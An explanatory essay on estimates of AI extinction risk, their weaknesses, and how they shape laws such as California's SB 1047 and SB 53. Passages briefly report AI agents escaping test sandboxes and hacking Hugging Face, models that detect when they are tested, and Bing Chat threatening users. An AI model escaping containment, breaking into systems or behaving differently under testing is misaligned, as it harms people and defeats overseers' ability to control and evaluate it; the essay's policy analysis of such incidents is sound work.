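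| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | Same | None | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
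| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

Another group of experts was far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, conducted in late 2025, that questioned 272 experts in three rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. By comparison, the institute's panel gave no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event that needs only 50 deaths. People who rate a long list of dangers one at a time may give each a modest probability without noticing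 how high the combined probability is.

### Individual estimates

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, with Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Many of these estimates refer to different scenarios or periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put extinction at about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's forecast assumes that governments do nothing, so passing a law could lower the probability. Averaging his figure with Irving's would give a number that doesn't represent either man's view.

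Reporters can also change a figure by accident. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade" instead, although the article itself gives the correct period. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Shendruk objects that the figure has no data behind it, but also describes it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If the same 10% risk covers a little over four years instead of ten, the annual risk more than doubles.

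Repetition can then make a figure look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to AI Impacts' question. Their answers varied much less than those of human experts, probably because their training data included published polls. A legislative aide who asks a chatbot to check the 10% figure may therefore get the survey's own result rather than an independent estimate.

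### What weakens the numbers

The most familiar objection is the low response rate. If nine in ten people don't reply, those who do may be unusually worried. AI Impacts has a good answer. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Portfolio reports that the sample still probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. AI Impacts, which is defending its survey against a rival, says O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.

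The wording of the AI Impacts survey questions is harder to defend. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two definitions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking for a probability of extinction already encourages people to take the idea seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before they saw any mention of extinction.

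Forecasters cannot build a track record on human extinction, because it can happen at most once and no one would be left to check their predictions. They do have a record on AI progress, which suggests that they have underestimated its pace. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it is little evidence about whether capable systems will be lethal.

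Experts also lack a shared model of how the catastrophe would happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, which separates them from religious arguments. In the same article, people worried about extinction suggest that an AI could trick someone into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that the many delicate steps involved would probably fail. Experiments could partly settle this disagreement, but a percentage alone doesn't show what the disagreement is about.

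### Whether lawmakers should use them at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They wrote that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but there is no comparable set of past events for extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no theory of AI allows a similar calculation. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

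AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' estimates are rough but argues that policy relies on guesses anyway. Suppose an audit requirement would cost companies $10 million a year and halve the chance of a $1 billion accident. The requirement would pay for itself if the chance without audits were above 2% a year. A legislator who rejects the audits as too expensive is in effect assuming that the chance is lower.

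The reply works well for a harm of that size, because legislators can debate whether 2% is plausible, and incident reports will gradually help them judge. It works less well for extinction, a loss so large that even a tiny probability would seem to justify almost any expense. The decision then depends entirely on a number that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a number shouldn't justify a costly restriction by itself. Their argument has less force against cheap measures such as incident reporting, which are worthwhile across a very wide range of estimates.

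### Hubinger's estimate and the British safety limit

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an activity should normally impose on a member of the public for the wider benefit of society. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

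If Hubinger's estimate is treated as a 10% risk over ten years, with the same risk each year, the yearly risk is about 1.05%, because (1 − 0.0105)^10 ≈ 0.9. Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's yearly risk of dying this way. It is about a hundred times the British limit and roughly equal to the average Briton's yearly risk of dying from all causes.

If Hubinger's estimate is right, the British approach would rule out the activity until developers had cut the risk by about 99%, almost regardless of its benefits. If the estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within the limit but well above the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable, so developers would still have to keep reducing the risk.

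The comparison is questionable for three reasons. First, the regulator designed its limit for estimates that chemical plant operators build from records of how often valves and pumps fail, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement. Second, the assumption of equal yearly risk is doubtful. If existing systems cannot yet cause an irreversible loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, most of the risk presumably lies in later years, with later models. Third, the British limit applies to an operator who can shut the plant, but Hubinger's figure covers every developer in the world, so one company that stopped might reduce it only slightly.

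These objections weaken the conclusion that AI development must stop at once, but they do not show that the risk is small. Anyone who claims that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year also needs evidence, and has no better record of past cases to draw on than those who claim it is higher.

### The numbers in politics

In October 2026 California state senator Josh Becker used the 10% figure to promote his proposed Frontier AI Safety Act. He asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had made a similar comparison a month earlier, using an imaginary head of safety at Boeing. It added that the figure sounds different to insiders, who may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

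The comparison is persuasive because passengers already expect the state to certify aircraft, but it is inexact. Nobody can opt out of extinction the way a passenger can refuse to board, so the case for regulation is stronger than Becker's comparison suggests. On the other hand, daily crashes would soon confirm a 10% risk per flight, and an estimate of extinction risk can't be checked that way.

Becker's bill would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report their safety spending publicly and submit to independent verification. The spending rule resembles the request in the 2024 *Science* paper. These duties would be just as sensible if the risk were 1% rather than 10%, and the 10% estimate does not help determine what share of research a company should devote to safety.

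On 5 October 2026 Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked a panel of company executives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know", as Dugan reported for the *Wall Street Journal*. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

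Dwyer avoided giving an estimate but committed to a limit. If a 1% risk is unacceptable, OpenAI needs some reason to believe its own work poses less, and a legislator could fairly ask to see that reason. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, told the same hearing that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. The council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch", and could pass either without deciding whether Coxon's estimate was right.

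### Why California's law contains no probability

California's SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A probability threshold would have been very hard to enforce because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability. A company's expert could estimate 0.1% and the state's expert 10%, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them. A company might even avoid studying a danger in case its own researchers estimated a probability above the threshold.

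Courts have long experience with the words the legislature chose, "foreseeable" and "material". In negligence cases, judges ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the general kind of harm. "Material" excludes risks too slight to affect a sensible decision. Neither word requires a calculation, and courts can adapt how they apply both as evidence accumulates. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face makes it much harder for any developer to argue that an AI agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

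If Anthropic ever claimed that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, the state could cite the public estimate in Hubinger's post. The estimate would be less useful for proving that a particular model created a risk of a particular incident, because it covers the industry in general and does not identify a model or an incident.

The drawback of this flexibility is that companies can interpret the same words differently. One may treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a deadly incident as material, while another dismisses it.

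### Proposals for numerical risk limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes risk thresholds as a partial remedy. A risk threshold combines a severity with a probability, for example no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which take effect when a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a company can set its capability thresholds wherever it likes.

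Koessler and her co-authors propose that companies start from the level of risk that society should accept and work out the capabilities at which a model would exceed it. Companies would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on capability tests, because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release alone. The estimates could play a more direct part if they improve. The authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level, since the public bears the risk.

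Estimating marginal risk would require knowing how many groups are attempting an attack and how much a model raises their chance of success. In a hypothetical case, ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The marginal risk is then 10 × 0.2%, or one extra successful attack every 50 years. If there are actually 100 groups and the increase is two percentage points, the marginal risk is two extra successful attacks every year. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the number of groups. Controlled trials could measure only part of the increase, because no one can safely run the final steps.

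The rule would also have to define whose risk it limits. The British regulator treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, but it wrote that limit for a single industrial site. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, which is nearly 4% a year for the whole world. A government would have to divide the total risk it accepts among companies or models, and decide what happens if a new developer arrives after that total is used up.

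## How much evidence lawmakers should need before they act

Lawmakers who leave probabilities out of a statute still have to decide how much evidence justifies passing it. Researchers need time to test a frontier model and observe how people use it, and by then developers have often released the next one. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and her co-authors describes the same two errors but adds that, since California passed SB 53, models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases, so some risks that were once hypothetical had been documented.

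The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence about harm from AI-generated media, but for dangers from future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in. The team wrote in 2025 that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

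Lawmakers can act as a precaution, weigh costs against benefits, wait for demonstrated harm, or pass a law whose first purpose is to produce evidence.

### Precaution

The case for precaution starts from the fact that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can undo an extinction or recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, whereas a government can repeal a bad law. Regulating by trial and error, as societies have done with most technologies, works only if society survives its mistakes.

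Lawmakers can have good evidence of a catastrophic risk before any catastrophe has happened. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. A long safe record can also mislead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, which ended in an explosion.

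Early decisions can also be hard to reverse for technical reasons. The internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. Governments punished Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute some of today's losses from hacking to that failure to fix them.

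Precaution can also count against a restriction, because restrictions can cause irreversible harm too. If a pause in AI development delayed a new drug by five years, people could die waiting for it. A ban on training stronger models might give lasting power to whichever companies already had the strongest ones. A legislator who rejected every policy that could cause irreversible harm would have to reject both continued AI development and the ban.

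Extinction is worse than a delayed drug, so lawmakers have some reason to take precautions even when the probability of extinction is low. But this argument doesn't establish how low the probability must be before an expensive restriction is no longer justified.

### Cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, lawmakers estimate all of a rule's gains and losses, and adopt the rule if the gains are larger. They count a drug that the rule would delay as well as an accident it would prevent. They can also use this method to work out the value of better evidence.

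Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model will cause a $10 billion accident, and a restriction costing $500 million would prevent it. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.04 × $10 billion, or $400 million, so the restriction costs more than it saves. Now suppose that $20 million of compulsory tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Lawmakers would then impose the restriction only in the 4% of cases that need it, at an expected cost of 0.04 × $500 million, or $20 million. Including the tests, the expected total falls from $400 million to $40 million. Even if the tests missed half of the dangerous cases, the total would be $230 million: $20 million for tests, $10 million for restrictions and $200 million for accidents the tests failed to predict.

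Real lawmakers may have no figure to use in place of the 4%. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies create uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate how likely or how large the harm would be. Fry adds that whoever defines the risks also decides whose interests matter, and may overlook marginalised groups.

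When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, an analyst can partly compensate by trying a range of values. This works for cheap measures such as incident reporting. But a ban on training larger models would look wise at the high end of the range and wasteful at the low end, so the analysis would not resolve the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is.

### Marginal risk: an example from biology

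The analysis should count only a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk and to compare models with earlier technologies such as search engines. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses the same idea to argue for delay. Casper and colleagues quote his view that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks.

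The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In a hypothetical trial, 300 people with no training in biology try to write a correct plan for a harmless laboratory procedure, chosen because it resembles one step in making a weapon. One hundred have only a search engine, one hundred have a search engine and last year's best model, and one hundred have a search engine and this year's model. In these groups, 10, 25 and 30 people succeed, respectively.

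Suppose a new model raises people's success rate at a dangerous task by 20 percentage points compared with a search engine alone, but by only five compared with last year's model. If regulators always used the previous model as the baseline, each release could look nearly harmless while the total danger kept growing. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by disregarding information a model provides only if people can already find it in a source other than a foundation model.

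Even the 20-point difference does not measure the added risk of an attack, because someone with a correct plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back.

Published test results leave a similar gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. This is strong evidence that the model knows a lot about viruses, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk, which depends on how much better a novice does with the model than without it.

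### Waiting for demonstrated harm

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

A good argument for waiting is that a law written before the harm appears may regulate the wrong thing. In the months after the veto, developers made much of their progress by using more computation when they run a model, as well as when they train it. A legislature that assumed in 2024 that training computation would remain a good measure of danger would soon have had to reconsider. Laws are also hard to repeal once officials and compliance departments have organised their work around them.

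Waiting to act makes sense if evidence will accumulate in the meantime, but Casper and colleagues argue that it often won't, and that demanding strong evidence can delay the rules that would produce it. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report that other developers could learn from. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and most computer science academics have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

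The tobacco industry is the standard example of harmful delay. Robust studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research found the same link. The companies publicly emphasised uncertainty and successfully lobbied to limit the first compulsory warning, in 1966, to a single line on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues, who also use this case, put the companies' payments under a 1998 legal settlement at $200–240 billion over its first 25 years, but say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The tobacco case shows why lawmakers shouldn't let the companies that hold the evidence decide when there is enough of it, even though some people who ask for more evidence are sincere.

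Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. The paper lists 15 process measures for AI, including registration of models, risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

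The boundary is less clear than the food example suggests. Requiring an independent risk assessment is a process rule, but it also delays the product if the company cannot release its model until the assessor has finished. Casper and colleagues call the cost of making a few extra companies register "practically negligible", which is fair for filling in a form but not for a full audit.

### Laws that produce evidence

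The California Report, which Newsom requested after his veto, offers a way to act on this argument. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies share what they know about their models and outsiders check it. They would have policymakers use not only observed harm as evidence, but also historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

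The oil industry shows the value of both expert forecasts and independent checks. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The researchers were worth trusting, and their simulations were good evidence long before most of the damage occurred. But without independent checks, the public had no good way to tell that the company's statements contradicted its own research. The California Report therefore recommends outside evaluation, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, in addition to disclosure by companies.

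Several people who worked on the report, including Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, had signed a 2024 article saying that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised that article, partly because five of its seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The report is still compatible with the article, because a duty to report commits a government to very little. Lawmakers can impose that duty on modest evidence and ask for more evidence before they restrict anything.

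Many scientists want reporting duties for their own work. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers from around the world ask policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

Verification is the weak point so far. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so it has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and her co-authors defend the law but accept that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

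Evidence also has to arrive in time, and someone has to act on it. A legislature could speed up its response by deciding in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules. The 2024 article asked for such a blueprint, but Casper and colleagues found the request too vague to act on.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

When the evidence is weak in both directions, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. SB 53 lets developers release their models first and leaves the state to prove any violation afterwards. Requiring a safety case puts the burden on the developer, who must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain requires safety cases from operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms.

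The developer divides its main claim into smaller ones that can be tested. For a model that can provide a lot of information about viruses, the main claim might be that releasing it won't materially increase the chance of a biological attack. The developer could support this by showing that the model gives novices no useful help. If the developer can't show that, it has to argue that its safeguards block such help even when skilled testers try to get around them, and that its security would stop a thief from taking the weights and removing the safeguards. A regulator can then examine each claim separately and see which ones the whole argument depends on.

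Some developers have already accepted part of this burden voluntarily. In 2025 several added safeguards before release because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

A safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. The developer chooses the claims and runs many of the tests, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A safety case may also be persuasive but omit the failure that matters. One written for OpenAI's July 2026 security test would have been worthless if it had assumed that the agents could not leave the test environment.

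The government therefore needs staff who can find such gaps and are willing to reject the argument. It also has to set a realistic standard of proof. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, so requiring certainty would amount to a ban.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who oppose basing policy on extinction estimates, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They think the slow pace gives people time to notice problems and correct them.

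They would therefore put resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, ahead of restrictions on who may develop powerful models. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. A society that relied on keeping models away from attackers would also be badly prepared when one leaked. Defences often work better where a model's output is used than in the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email may lack the information needed to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can block the fraudulent message when it arrives.

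Bengio and colleagues do not recommend particular policies, but they also consider resilience, such as stronger critical infrastructure, important because they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes. The case for resilience is strongest for harms people can recover from. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but an engineered virus could kill many people before anyone had a vaccine.

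Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents during development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting them. Defenders of the normal-technology view could reply that this was still hacking, which better security can prevent, and that Hugging Face survived. That reply is reasonable for this attack but would be weaker if the models had attacked a power grid.

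### Present harms

Another objection to the warnings is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud and fake sexual images of real people. There is some evidence of this shift in the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these subjects out to concentrate on "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues intend it to complement the work of a UN scientific panel with a broader remit, but a legislator who reads only their report will learn less about those harms.

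The usual reply is that legislatures can deal with both current harms and catastrophic risk, and some have. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring and policing, and places duties on developers of the most capable models. Colorado has a law against discrimination by automated decision systems, and Utah requires many chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. This is a good answer to the claim that one concern must crowd out the other, but it does less to defend any single law. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophe so narrowly that most cases of fraud or discrimination will never appear in the reports it requires.

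Campaigners against AI discrimination can point to people whom AI has already harmed, but they face the same demand for proof as those who warn about extinction. Casper and colleagues report that Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, dismissed proposals on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of a problem.

### One set of incidents, two readings

The containment failures of 2026 gave lawmakers the kind of evidence that Newsom and Lofgren had found missing, but experts disagreed about what it showed. The scientists who signed the October letter (463, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*) concluded that voluntary promises were not enough and that developers needed common standards and independent oversight. Yann LeCun blamed developers for building bad sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run tests. He told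 Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

LeCun also argued, at an event in Seoul the day before the letter appeared, that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take control. He added that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

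The two sides agree about much of the cause. The scientists' letter, as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, attributes some incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported hacking by their models after OpenAI's incident, and a mistake repeated at four companies suggests that good intentions are not enough. LeCun's comparison with jets also suggests this, since manufacturers must satisfy a regulator before their aircraft may carry passengers.

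Further evidence could show who is right about the cause. LeCun's reading would gain support if every escape used a flaw that a routine security check would have caught, and if escapes stopped once companies repaired their sandboxes, even as models improved. It would lose support if agents broke out of well-built sandboxes through previously unknown flaws, or carried on after their operators told them to stop. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models have already exploited unknown flaws. But an agent can do that while following its instructions, so investigators would also need to know what its operators had asked for.

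The need for binding rules depends on how companies behave. Lawmakers would have less reason to compel strict containment if the major developers adopted it voluntarily and outside inspectors confirmed it. They would have more reason if a company that had promised strict containment suffered another avoidable escape, even if LeCun were right about the cause.

A year without reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies might have contained their models or left incidents unreported. The scientists' proposed registry could help if developers had to report near misses as well as successful attacks. Each entry would need to record the agent's instructions, whether anyone already knew of the flaw it exploited, and whether it stopped when told to.

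## How warnings reach the people who draft laws

The scientists who asked for an incident registry in October 2026 had no power to create one. Someone has to turn such a request into clauses, find a legislator to introduce them and defend them through months of amendment. Witnesses, policy researchers, advocacy groups, expert commissions and private briefers share this work, and they usually change the warning in the process. California is the best case because its legislature passed two bills on the subject in two years and its staff recorded what came out of the second one.

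### Testimony in the US Senate

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would write. Altman suggested independent audits, tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and a federal agency to license the most capable models.

In July the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might supply missing steps for a large biological attack, and he asked for a testing and auditing regime. Russell called for a power to recall systems that broke the rules, and a kill switch for any that copied themselves or broke into other computers. Bengio asked for international coordination and much more safety research.

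A hearing can make a warning more specific than a signed statement can, because senators can ask a witness what to do about the danger. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models. The framework was close to what Altman had described, but Congress never enacted it.

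Testimony doesn't commit the witness to anything either. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### A paper that listed the duties

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some worked at universities and think tanks, others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication.

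They turned these problems into a list of measures that a drafter could use. Governments would need a process for setting safety standards, rules on registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences. At a minimum, developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

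The paper appeared just over five weeks after the extinction statement, which had left all these choices open. It still left penalties and exact definitions to legislators. Involving company staff probably made the list more workable, and it also gave companies that would be regulated an early say in what the list contained.

### SB 1047 and its sponsors

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by proposing the idea, helping with the drafting and recruiting supporters. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the political arm of the non-profit that had collected signatures for the extinction statement nine months earlier, which makes this the most direct link between an open letter and a California bill.

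The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, describes the earlier bill's main duties. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess the model, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

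The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computation for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. A developer that had spent $200 million on computation for a model that then caused deaths could have faced a penalty of $20 million the first time and $60 million the next.

Leading scientists disagreed publicly about the bill, so a legislator who wanted to follow their advice had to choose among them. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, and Li argued that it would damage academic research and open-source development. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk backed it.

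Wiener made concessions in August 2024, largely in response to Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. He also changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", and removed the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still preferred federal rules.

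### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence when smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

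Newsom complained about evidence and method but did not dismiss the warnings. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might well have to act without Congress.

Governor Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 casts doubt on one of his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, that it didn't cover smaller models. SB 53 also targets the largest models, and it reserves its heavier duties for the richest companies. Its duties are much lighter overall than SB 1047's, which better explains why he signed it.

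The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto of SB 1047 to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The centre is an interested party, since its political arm had sponsored the bill. But Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had openly opposed the bill, so the pressure was real, even if nobody outside the governor's office can say how much it affected the decision.

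### The expert group

After the veto, Newsom turned to Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They led a working group that published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June. The group recommended that companies disclose more and that outsiders check what they disclose.

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that perhaps the report's biggest surprise was how closely its principles echoed the vetoed bill. Li, after all, had lobbied against that bill. The report and the bill both included transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, but the group did not revive the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

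A commission of this kind gives a warning official standing. Newsom would have struggled to call a bill unscientific when it followed a report he had commissioned, and the report was harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners because one of its co-leaders had opposed SB 1047. But the commission also shifted the discussion from how to stop a dangerous release to how the state could learn about one.

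### How SB 53 grew and shrank

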